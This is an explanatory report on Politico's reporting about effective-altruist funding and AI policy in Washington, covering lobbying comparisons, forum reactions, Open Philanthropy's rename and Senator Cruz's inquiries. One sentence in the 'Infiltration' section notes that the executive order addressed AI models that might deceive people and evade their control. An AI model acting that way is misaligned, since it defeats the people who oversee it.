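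Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how they affected ratings of immediate harms. A minus sign means less concern, as the distraction theory predicts. The adjusted p-value accounts for the effects that a study with many tests will find by chance.

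| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

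Only one of the seven estimates suggests distraction. It falls just short of statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two impact estimates is a small fall of about 0.16 points out of ten. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

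The experiments are good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about Congress. A participant could give every risk the highest rating, whereas a committee that spends its morning on biological weapons can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. The participants also read a few headlines once, while legislators heard warnings for months from advisers whose jobs often depended on the donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. Hoes was also careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

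Legislators want to be re-elected, so public opinion still matters to them, and extinction may not be the best subject for holding the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation.

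Another version of the charge is that talk of all-powerful AI worsens current harms by attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. It concedes that warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down current harms. A proposal to screen DNA orders does not fit that description. But Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Bordelon that the movement's people in Washington were making "pretty abstract arguments about a pretty abstract concern".

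### Was the money "overwhelmingly lopsided"?

Hanson also told Bordelon that "the money is overwhelmingly lopsided", referring to support for AI policy fellows and staff. He had a point in that narrow sense, since Horizon had more than twice as many AI fellows in 2023 as the partly company-funded AAAS cohort.

He went further, saying that technology people who disagreed with the effective altruists lacked "funding or organizations to make a counter-position". The lobbying records contradict this. According to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the people who lobbied on AI in 2023. The US Chamber of Commerce had 81 of these lobbyists and Microsoft had 60. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI that year, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according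 to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

The sums of money are harder to compare. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI by October 2023, according to Semafor, but that total covers several years and much more than policy work in Washington. Public Citizen cites $957 million in lobbying spending in 2023 by organisations that lobbied on AI that year, but that figure covers their lobbying on every subject.

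A fairer comparison would use only the foundation's main Washington grants. RAND received about $30 million in 2023, and Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million. CSET's two largest grants come to about $24 million a year when spread evenly over their terms. The total is roughly $66 million, or 7% of the lobbying organisations' $957 million. So if those organisations devoted more than about 7% of their spending to AI, they spent more on it than the foundation gave its main Washington grantees. Nobody knows the true share, because lobbying reports do not divide spending by subject. The comparison is also rough because some of RAND's money was for biosecurity, and companies pay for think tanks and advertising as well as lobbyists.

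Little of this money belonged to advocates of strict rules on bias or privacy. Unions, universities, civil rights groups and AI safety groups shared the remaining 15% of lobbyists. These advocates therefore had much less money than the companies, and probably less than Open Philanthropy. The companies were the more direct obstacle because many of them opposed new regulation, while the foundation's grantees mostly talked about other issues.

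AI developers have since built up their own lobbying. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The second quarter was a record for OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent $3.17 million between them, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta then spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. For the wider industry, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 companies and their trade associations between January and March.

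Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research is about twice what Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. But the grant funds an organisation that studies AI safety, not efforts to persuade officials. AI companies and executives also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic is hard to place on either side of this comparison because it has asked for some of the rules that safety groups want but has also circulated a bill that many of them disliked.

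### The industry campaign of 2024

Hanson had thought opposition was lacking, but it soon gained ground. In 2024 Bordelon described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were also involved. Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced models in 2023, now said he needed to know the specific threat before he could legislate. He had already been noncommittal in November 2023, however. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

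ABC News found that lobbyists concentrated on education, using briefing papers and slides to explain how AI worked. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said their "constant theme" was that Congress should not copy the European Union's AI law. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who also heads the Future of Life Institute, is a leading figure in the supposedly dominant extreme-risk camp, but he apparently felt unheard. He compared academics' position to trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

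The industry's campaign also provides a rough test of the crowding-out argument. If fear of extinction had been holding back bills on bias and privacy, those bills should have done better as the fear lost influence in Congress. Instead, lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the campaign had succeeded, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. The test is imperfect because many of the companies playing down catastrophic risk also resisted other regulation, so the influence of extinction fears and the opposition to other rules changed at the same time. Still, organised opposition to AI regulation in general more easily explains the result than competition for attention among supporters of regulation.

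## How did the AI safety field respond?

Several people in the AI safety field wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they did not recognise the coordinated network Politico had described. Others there thought Bordelon had found real problems. The argument moved from the fairness of the articles to the field's strategy, particularly whether it had relied too much on quiet work with officials and too little on persuading the public.

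### The first reactions

The forum post that shared the first story, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, drew only eight comments. Its writer thought the article implied that the movement was extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. One commenter said Politico had a history of bad-faith coverage and had held criticism of effective altruists to a much lower standard than defence of them.

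Bordelon quoted Mike Levine's argument that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden the largest companies, then reported that many experts disagreed. One commenter called this a refutation "without any arguments", which was a little unfair, since Deborah Raji had given Politico a reason. The same commenter conceded that a law would have to contain the exemption for smaller developers that Levine described.

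Others objected to Suresh Venkatasubramanian's questions about how likely the catastrophes were and how anyone knew. They said effective altruists had written about this at great length and a reporter could have found the posts in a few minutes. Another participant replied that those posts were full of jargon and assumed readers already accepted the work of people like Nick Bostrom. This participant also thought that the field relied on arguments where it needed evidence, and that it measured the results of AI safety grants far less carefully than GiveWell measured those of charities. This reply seems to answer Venkatasubramanian better, since he was asking how well supported the claims were, not how much had been written about them.

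One commenter said that raising Open Philanthropy's potential conflicts of interest, including its investments, board seats and marriage ties, was "a very reasonable thing to say". The commenter trusted the foundation but did not think people who trusted it less were acting in bad faith. The commenter also estimated a 70% chance that an honest study of how companies and foundations seek influence in Congress would find Horizon's risks fairly ordinary. The older industry-funded fellowships support this view, though nobody has made the systematic comparison the commenter wanted.

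Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among effective altruists, responded more cheerfully in November 2023. His essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* listed among the movement's achievements that it had become so influential on AI legislation that Politico accused it of taking over Washington. The tone was playful, but he counted as a success what Bordelon's critics considered the problem. His list does not corroborate the charge, because his evidence for the influence was Politico's own reporting. When Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the forum, the reader elifland replied that it showed the movement had done some really good things, but not that it had been good for the world on balance. This objection applies especially to political influence, which can make laws worse as well as better.

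In January 2024 Evan Gaensbauer, who had been involved in effective altruism since 2011, compiled *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism* (Gaensbauer, 2024), which lists 11 Politico articles and eight pieces from other outlets that Bordelon had cited. He explained that policymakers read Politico, so people in the field should know how it portrayed them. He also wanted to help anyone writing a reply, and was considering writing one himself. Having read Bordelon's work on other technology lobbies, he doubted that the reporter was especially hostile to effective altruism.

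A forum user called gergo warned that a list of critical articles, with speculation about what a journalist might do next, could make the movement look like the coordinated body it denied being. Nicholas Kross thought the only legitimate reason for such a list was to prepare replies, and asked who would read them and where they would appear. A rebuttal on the forum would mostly reach people who already disagreed with Politico.

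### Quiet work or public campaigning

Politico's sources thought the donors had too much access to officials. Critics in the October thread raised a complaint that Bordelon had not made, that the donors had neglected the public. A commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, as saying that many effective-altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because they could lose influence with the AI companies. Another participant urged the movement to take the articles as a prompt to do better at advocacy.

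The fullest version of this argument came in December 2024, in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. He wrote that anyone who believed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he thought public argument could achieve only a limited amount while the evidence was unclear and AI failures had caused few deaths. He gave most of the credit for concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples of that progress included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice, the companies' own safety policies and the controls on chip exports.

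Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, answered that his best guess was that these efforts had together done more harm than good, though he stressed that he wasn't confident. He thought the export controls were helping to drive an arms race with China, and that the companies' policies had delayed regulation that did not rely on companies to supervise themselves. He liked much of Biden's executive order but thought it had polarised opinion on AI risk by mixing extinction with short-term issues that already divided the parties. He blamed the setting in which people had done this work, where they often could not be honest about their motives, and called some of it "conspiratorial and secretive".

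Habryka wanted nearly the opposite of what the critics in Politico's report wanted, though his criticism sounds similar. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought Congress was hearing too much about extinction, while he thought the people who feared it should have talked about it more openly.

Habryka and Muehlhauser agreed that political will was scarce but disagreed about what officials and experts could usefully do before it existed. Muehlhauser thought they could prepare policies and get some of them adopted. Habryka argued that people who push ahead without public support end up attaching their cause to whatever is politically convenient, and then lose when power changes hands. The revocation of the executive order fits his account, although a new president could have revoked a more popular order too. On the other side, the supporters of SB 1047 fought for it in public and still lost, and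 Trippenbach and colleagues had found no sustained mobilisation from campaigns about existential risk.

Campos and Schiff give a scholarly version of the case for campaigning. They describe an elite-led project that early on presented AI risk as a technical problem for researchers, which left ordinary people with little to do, while animal welfare and climate campaigners presented their causes as social problems. The largest protest movement on AI safety was still very small when they wrote, and most of its participants were experts. They argue that a cause without a public base cannot count on people to protest, form local groups or call their representatives, and that it depends on a few rich donors and suffers when one of them fails, as Sam Bankman-Fried did.

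Campos and Schiff's most useful example is Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner who got concessions from companies such as Revlon with very little money. He threatened their reputations with advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly with their employees. The threat gave him bargaining power, which he used in those conversations to get specific changes. On this model, Muehlhauser and Habryka were each defending half of a strategy. Campos and Schiff also discuss the "radical flank effect", in which radicals make moderates seem reasonable to negotiate with. Researchers have found that it can help or hurt a cause.

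Open Philanthropy was already familiar with corporate pressure campaigns. In an essay for Coefficient Giving, Alexander Berger praises such campaigns and credits commitments from corporations with most of what the organisation has achieved for farm animals. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain why the AI side of the field had so little campaigning. One possible reason is that a food company can change how it buys eggs and carry on, while a pause would mean an AI company suspending its main business.

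Friendship may be another reason. Campos and Schiff note that the people building advanced AI and those trying to prevent its harms move in the same social circles, and compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They think these ties may limit what the field's core organisations will fund, which is consistent with Elmore's claim but does not confirm it.

They also find it paradoxical that the field formed alliances with AI companies but largely failed to form them with AI ethics researchers, its more natural allies. Resentment over past slights made cooperation with those researchers harder. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted the same way two years earlier, after Google pushed out Timnit Gebru over a paper on the problems of language models. One commenter in the October thread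 had wondered how people working on catastrophic risk could visibly show they were willing to cooperate with the other camp. Campos and Schiff relay a proposal to start with policies that both sides want.

### Muehlhauser's account of the grants

Three weeks before his exchange with Habryka over strategy, Muehlhauser posted a long list of corrections about what Open Philanthropy funded. He was mainly answering effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He added a few points for outsiders and said that "policy media" focused on the foundation's AI grants, but he did not name Politico.

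He wrote that AI was a minority of the foundation's work and that global health had received far more funding. Most of the AI money, he added, had gone to developing talent and basic research. His colleagues on AI spent almost no time advocating particular policies. They funded many people and organisations to develop and debate ideas, and these grantees sometimes promoted nearly opposite policies. Hundreds of them disagreed with the foundation about fundamental premises, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk.

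This is a good reply to anyone who thought the foundation was dictating bills. It is less reassuring about the influence Bordelon had described in his newsletter interview, which works through the choice of people and subjects. "Talent development" is a fair description of Horizon's fellowships, for example. The claim about hundreds of dissenters would be strong evidence of open-mindedness if the foundation published a list, but it is in some tension with the 2021 call for fellows aligned with its priorities.

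Muehlhauser also said that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in their official communications, and that some promoted policies nearly all those companies opposed. Michael Dickens asked for examples, and in January 2025 Muehlhauser posted about 30 links that a colleague had collected. Habryka questioned two of the names. Muehlhauser defended one, but acknowledged that the list wrongly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which the foundation had never funded. The other links still show that the foundation's staff and grantees felt free to attack OpenAI and its rivals. But most of the links led to individuals' social media posts, and Dickens had asked about organisations.

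The links also don't show whether grantees felt free to criticise the foundation. Bordelon's anonymous sources had described a fear of doing so. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with their critics, but his "honest best guess" was that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could well affect whether an application succeeded. He said so openly, which Bordelon's sources had not felt able to do. But he gave no example of it happening, and he was hardly a neutral witness, since by his own account Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money.

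Others described a subtler pressure. A sceptic who posts as titotal said there was "massive social pressure" among effective altruists to take extinction from AI seriously, so people who secretly thought it was nonsense gave diplomatic answers. Ignoring sceptics can leave a field as uniform as taking away their grants can. Matthew Barnett, who also leans towards scepticism, had not felt much censored, but said his arguments had mostly been ignored.

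### Did the foundation avoid right-of-centre groups?

In the same list, Muehlhauser wrote that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre and had left-leaning contacts. He said this made work that engaged conservatives urgent and neglected, and that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". A forum user called Jason pointed out that Muehlhauser had not mentioned Good Ventures there. Jason argued that if the largest donor had ruled out a whole area, people needed to know before they quit their jobs to work in it.

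Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He rejected the stronger claim, then circulating, that the foundation avoided anything even slightly right of centre. David Mathers asked which kinds of advocacy he meant but got no answer in the thread.

Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about the limit's practical effect. Habryka argued that it gave people a strong incentive not to work with the political right, because Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money and other donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy suggested. Muehlhauser replied that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend. Both could be right, because people who expect a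 refusal do not start organisations, so a search for existing projects would find few.

Muehlhauser added that Good Ventures did fund plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, citing Horizon's fellows as an example. But placing a fellow from a nonpartisan programme in a Republican office is different from funding a conservative think tank. A donor can support many such placements while refusing to fund conservative think tanks, and that may matter to a senator who wants advice from people who share his principles.

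Habryka estimated that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024 came from Good Ventures, and offered to bet that it was more than 90%. Muehlhauser said the 95% was wrong. Berger later wrote that over $100 million had been directed from other donors that year. If Good Ventures gave $600 million, the figure Habryka used, its share was 600 ÷ 700, or about 86%, well below his estimate. But Habryka wanted to count only money that Open Philanthropy had caused people to give, and in one example he gave it half the credit. Counting half of the other donors' money makes the share 600 ÷ 650, or 92%, so he might narrowly have won his bet. Neither calculation is specific to AI policy, where Habryka accepted that the share could be substantially lower.

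### New partners, new donors and disclosure

By 2026 Horizon was working publicly with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning group. Harvard Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises a three-day event that August, with both groups as hosts, for people considering careers in AI policy. Samuel Hammond, who had defended the effective altruists in Bordelon's last article of 2023, worked at the foundation, so there was some sympathy between the two groups before the workshop. The reason for the partnership is unknown, and nobody involved has publicly linked it to the press coverage.

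The Foundation for American Innovation also trains conservatives itself. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* took 20 policy professionals for eight weeks in the summer of 2026, and its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* offers the same format to a winter 2027 cohort. Both are part-time, and the first is explicitly designed to fit around a job. This training avoids the main ethical objection to Horizon, because participants don't need an outside body to pay them while they work for a senator. It is again unknown whether Politico's stories had anything to do with these programs.

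Open Philanthropy's search for other donors has a better-documented explanation than press criticism. Berger writes that the organisation always meant to advise many funders and stayed separate from Good Ventures for that reason. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that donors other than herself and Moskovitz provided over $200 million in 2025, about twice the previous year's figure. Neither mentioned criticism in the press. Muehlhauser came closer to doing so in 2024, when he wrote that some organisations might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. He was conceding that the ties Politico had reported could be a practical handicap for a grantee, whether or not the reporting had prompted him to consider it.

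Many donors rely on the same advisers, so more donors do not necessarily bring more independent judgement. But according to Muehlhauser, the outside funders declined most of his team's suggestions. This is better for diversity of opinion than if they had funded whatever Good Ventures left over.

In November 2025, Coefficient Giving announced in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that each of its programmes would become a fund with its own page, listing the donors who agreed to be named. That could reveal more about where the money comes from. But each fund would also feature its own selection of grants, replacing the shared central database. Bordelon's best evidence had come from grant records, and a reporter repeating his work would now have to look in more places and could not assume that the featured grants were all of them. The organisation explained that the "radical transparency" of its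 early years, when it published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, had not scaled well. Neither it nor anyone else involved connected the new arrangements with press coverage, so it is unknown whether the stories influenced them.

Moskovitz and his wife reportedly transferred his Anthropic shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This is the only change with a reported motive close to the critics' complaints.

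### The new name and the old label

Open Philanthropy hired its first director of communications in the summer of 2024, and one of her first tasks was to review how it presented itself. The leadership discussed a new name in February 2025, and an agency came up with "Coefficient Giving" (a coefficient is a number that multiplies another). The official reasons for the change were that the organisation now worked with many donors, that outsiders equated it with Good Ventures, and that people confused it with other organisations. Aaron Gertler of Coefficient Giving told the forum that some journalists had come to meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI.

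None of these explanations mentions Politico. The new name came two years after the stories, and the growth in outside donors is enough to explain it. A wish to escape bad publicity could have contributed, but no one involved has said so.

The organisation did not renounce effective altruism. Gertler said the relationship was unchanged and that it would go on funding groups that help the community grow. But Berger's several-page announcement for general readers never uses the phrase "effective altruism", though he writes about the same ideas, such as cost-effectiveness and finding neglected causes. The Open Philanthropy (2025) newsletter sent shortly before the change shows a similar concern with presentation. It promoted two posts by Berger and the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, on why they funded work to gain AI's benefits as well as to reduce its risks.

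There is a reasonable case for dropping the effective-altruist label. Marek Posard of RAND had called the quarrel over the movement a distraction for AI policy, and an official deciding whether to screen DNA orders doesn't need an opinion on utilitarianism. But a group that stops mentioning effective altruism while keeping the same donors can look more evasive when a reporter finds the link, and David Skaggs had already suspected Horizon of masking its connections. Scott Alexander avoided that risk by defending the label, pointing to what people had done under it. Publishing the donors' names would reduce the risk whatever the group calls itself.

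Forum users mostly discussed how the new name sounded. Nick Laing found it nerdy and clunky, and another long-standing member complained that effective-altruist organisations changed their names far too often. The change has done little to end the association with effective altruism. In November 2025, the month of the announcement, the Washington Examiner described Horizon in a headline as "Effective Altruism-linked", and in September 2026 Smith still explained Coefficient Giving to Semafor's readers by referring to its founders' sympathy for the movement.

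## How did the reports become a story of "EA capture"?

The effective-altruist label also stuck because journalists, investors and politicians found it useful. In the three years after Politico's stories, they retold the stories to their own audiences, and the claim changed. By September 2026, the Defense Department was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) called the movement the administration's "new villain" in the fight over how fast AI should develop.

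### The first retellings

Accounts of who was behind the money changed first. On 17 October 2023, four days after Bordelon's first story, Lazzaro wrote in her Fortune newsletter that the influence was covert and showed "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from the inside. She discussed the fellowships alongside the largest technology companies' lobbying budgets and the Supreme Court ruling that lets corporations spend without limit on elections, and ended by stressing the "commercial motives" behind regulation. Her description had some basis, since Moskovitz had made his fortune in Silicon Valley and owned shares in Anthropic. But her readers would probably have concluded that AI companies were paying congressional staff. Bordelon reported nothing like that until December, when the story was about the AAAS fellows.

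The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing", citing Moskovitz and Tuna's overwhelmingly Democratic donations and their foundations' support for left-wing causes. The label was fair about the couple's own donations but described the fellows poorly, since two of them worked for the Republican senators Rounds and Young. Bordelon had linked the fellows to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, but the newswire reported that the fellows themselves were working to shift policy in that direction. It did keep Mike Levine's statement that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing or placing them. Any news publisher with a large audience can reprint the newswire's stories for free, so a version like this can spread easily.

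The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, called AI safety an astroturf campaign for a cartel, meaning a fake grass-roots movement that served a few large companies. He had set out the underlying theory in a June 2023 essay, before any of the Politico stories, using an old comparison from the economics of regulation. Baptists support a ban on alcohol because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it raises the price of what they sell. In Andreessen's account, people who sincerely feared AI were the Baptists, and company bosses who wanted protection from competitors were the bootleggers.

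On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, but many commentators blamed effective altruism because of the outside directors' connections to it. The crisis made the movement's name familiar to people outside policy circles, and Bordelon's RAND story came out less than a month after the crisis ended. The dismissal also seemed to show effective altruists using their power against a company's commercial interests, which made it easier to believe they might do something similar in government.

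### "Infiltration" becomes a headline

In Bordelon's article of 30 December, the word "infiltration" came from one anonymous researcher. By March 2024 the accusation was in a Daily Beast headline, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. The article says that "new age ideologues" who think AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity have growing influence over policy. The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity does not require it to be conscious. The executive order, for example, addressed models that might deceive people and evade their control, which a system could do without consciousness.

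The Daily Beast first reported that RAND had drafted the order. An editor's note now corrects this, and the article says RAND "heavily shaped" the order. DailyAI had made a similar mistake in December. The mistake is easy to make because RAND supplied written drafts of some provisions, and a shortened account of this can sound as if RAND wrote the whole order.

The article's main news was a report for which the State Department had paid $250,000. The report compared the danger from AI with that from nuclear weapons and raised the possibility of prison for unauthorised development. Gladstone AI, Mark Beall's company, wrote the report and had taken no philanthropic money. One of the report's authors, Edouard Harris, said he was not an effective altruist, but The Daily Beast connected him with the movement because he had posted on LessWrong for years and had done some work with the Machine Intelligence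 Research Institute. The article added that there are "many ways to tell" who subscribes to the ideology. This test is so loose that almost anyone who has studied AI risk for long enough will count as part of the network, which makes the network look larger than it is.

### Two theories about the same money

The retellings contain two theories of what the donors were doing. Both start from the same facts: Open Philanthropy's grants, Horizon's fellows, RAND's contribution to the executive order, and the funders' ties to AI companies.

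| | Industry version | Ideology version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | AI companies and their investors | Effective altruists and their donors |
| Why they talk about extinction | It distracts from present harms or justifies rules that suit the leading companies | They believe in it |
| What they want from Congress | No rules on bias, privacy or copyright, or licensing that keeps out competitors | Heavy regulation, including limits on speech in some tellings |
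| Who loses | People whom AI already harms, and small developers | AI companies, conservatives, and the US in its competition with China |

The theories conflict most clearly over rules against bias and misinformation. In the industry version, the donors kept such rules off the agenda, whereas in the ideology version they used the fear of AI to bring them in. Evidence for one theory is therefore often evidence against the other. For example, if a fellow steered a senator away from algorithmic bias, that would support the industry version and weaken the ideology version.

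The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is a good example. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found many angles that it considered popular with effective altruists. The stories it listed included pieces on deepfakes, alleged bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. In 2023 critics had accused the same donors of drawing attention away from subjects like these. Tarbell replied that neither it nor its donors had any editorial control, and NBC had disclosed the funding in at least one relevant story.

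The Examiner also changed its account of who was in charge. The Tarbell story described the money as coming from technology donors who were sceptical of AI. In September 2026 the newspaper published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which attributes warnings about AI to groups backed by allies of Anthropic, a leading AI company. The two descriptions are compatible only if Anthropic's allies are sceptical of AI, or if a company can profit from alarm about its own product.

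Andreessen's cartel theory tries to combine the two versions by allowing that the donors are sincere while the companies benefit. This makes it harder to refute, because the donors' sincerity no longer counts against it. But the theory requires the leading companies to want the regulation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

### Senator Cruz asks agencies about their staff

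In July 2024 the claim became the subject of an official inquiry when Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF) about staff on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the NSF letter, dated 1 July.

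Cruz began by asking who had done the work required by Biden's order. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and in April the White House said they had completed everything due within 180 days. They had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, so Cruz suggested that outside organisations might have supplied the staff. A more ordinary explanation is that existing employees wrote the reports and guidance the order required. Cruz allowed for this, since he also asked how many employees had taken on AI work in addition to their other duties.

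His sources were mostly newspapers. He cited Bordelon's October 2023 story for the worry that fellows might serve their funders' interests. He cited a March 2024 New York Post article, whose headline said the movement was "secretly placing followers" in the White House, for the claim that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. That claim left out Horizon, which chose the fellows and paid them with money from several donors.

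Cruz then wrote that "in effect, large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. His two examples were Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who had helped to pay for staff in the White House science office. Both were rich and had investments in AI, but Schmidt no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz's own company, Asana, sells software for organising work. *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, the Senate Commerce Committee's press release about the letters, called the companies "Big Tech", which usually means firms such as Google and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft had helped to pay for AI fellows in 2023, but those were the AAAS fellows, who worked for senators of both parties and were not covered by the inquiry.

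Cruz also wrote that the IPA let agencies obtain talent "at no cost". This was wrong about Ben Buchanan, whose salary the government had reimbursed. It also seems inconsistent with Cruz's statement in the same letter that NSF had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions.

Cruz's concerns about record-keeping had more support. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete and accurate data on these assignments and did not know how often agencies used them. So nobody outside the agencies could check how many AI staff had come from outside bodies, or who was paying them. Cruz's questions were reasonable, even though the conclusion he had drawn in advance was not. He set a deadline of 15 July, but none of the four agencies appears to have published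 an answer.

### The letter to RAND

Cruz's letter of 13 September 2024 to Jason Matheny, RAND's president, is the clearest case of press reports leading to a congressional inquiry. Seven of its footnotes cite Politico, six of them for stories by Bordelon. Cruz relied on them for what he wrote about RAND's role in the executive order, its grants from Open Philanthropy and its connection with Horizon. He added an accusation that Bordelon had not made, that the order was a plan to control what Americans could say and see.

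Cruz opens the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee released, with a line about "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by the Biden administration on social media. The words come from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Cruz argues that the people and organisations behind the AI rules were "the very same ones" who had helped with that censorship.

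His evidence about RAND is that it had studied misinformation. The Department of Homeland Security awarded it research contracts on the subject in September 2021 and June 2022. A 2023 RAND report discussed tracking false information in virtual worlds, and an April 2024 paper suggested that the government set basic requirements for how AI platforms moderate content. A reader who dislikes government involvement in online speech could reasonably object to that proposal, but the letter does not show that RAND censored anybody, and it names nobody who worked on both the misinformation studies and the order. Neither Matheny nor Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants can explain the two contracts, because RAND received them before he arrived and before the grants were made.

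The order gave Cruz little support. Section 4, which he said laid out the plan to control speech, mostly dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and the security of very large models. Its instructions on labelling and authenticating AI-generated content came closest to speech, and these included studying the available tools and writing guidance for the government's own material.

Cruz relied on Vice President Kamala Harris to connect safety with censorship. At the British summit in November 2023, Harris had included misinformation among AI's "existential threats". She stretched the term deliberately because she wanted governments to pay more attention to present harms, a position closer to Deborah Raji's than to Matheny's. Cruz treated the two camps as one and held RAND responsible for both agendas.

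### "The charitable arm of these AI companies"

Cruz also described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. His footnote cites a February 2024 Politico story about lobbying by AI safety groups. A company's charitable arm normally gives away the company's money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which was fair to point out, and Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, but neither company financed or controlled the foundation.

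The description has become somewhat less wrong since then. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives, and it expects to handle some of their new wealth. But Moskovitz and Tuna had provided most of the $7 billion it had given away by September 2026. The Next Web reports that about half of Coefficient Giving's expected $2 billion in grants for 2026 was going to global health charities, which would be an unusual priority for an AI company's charitable arm.

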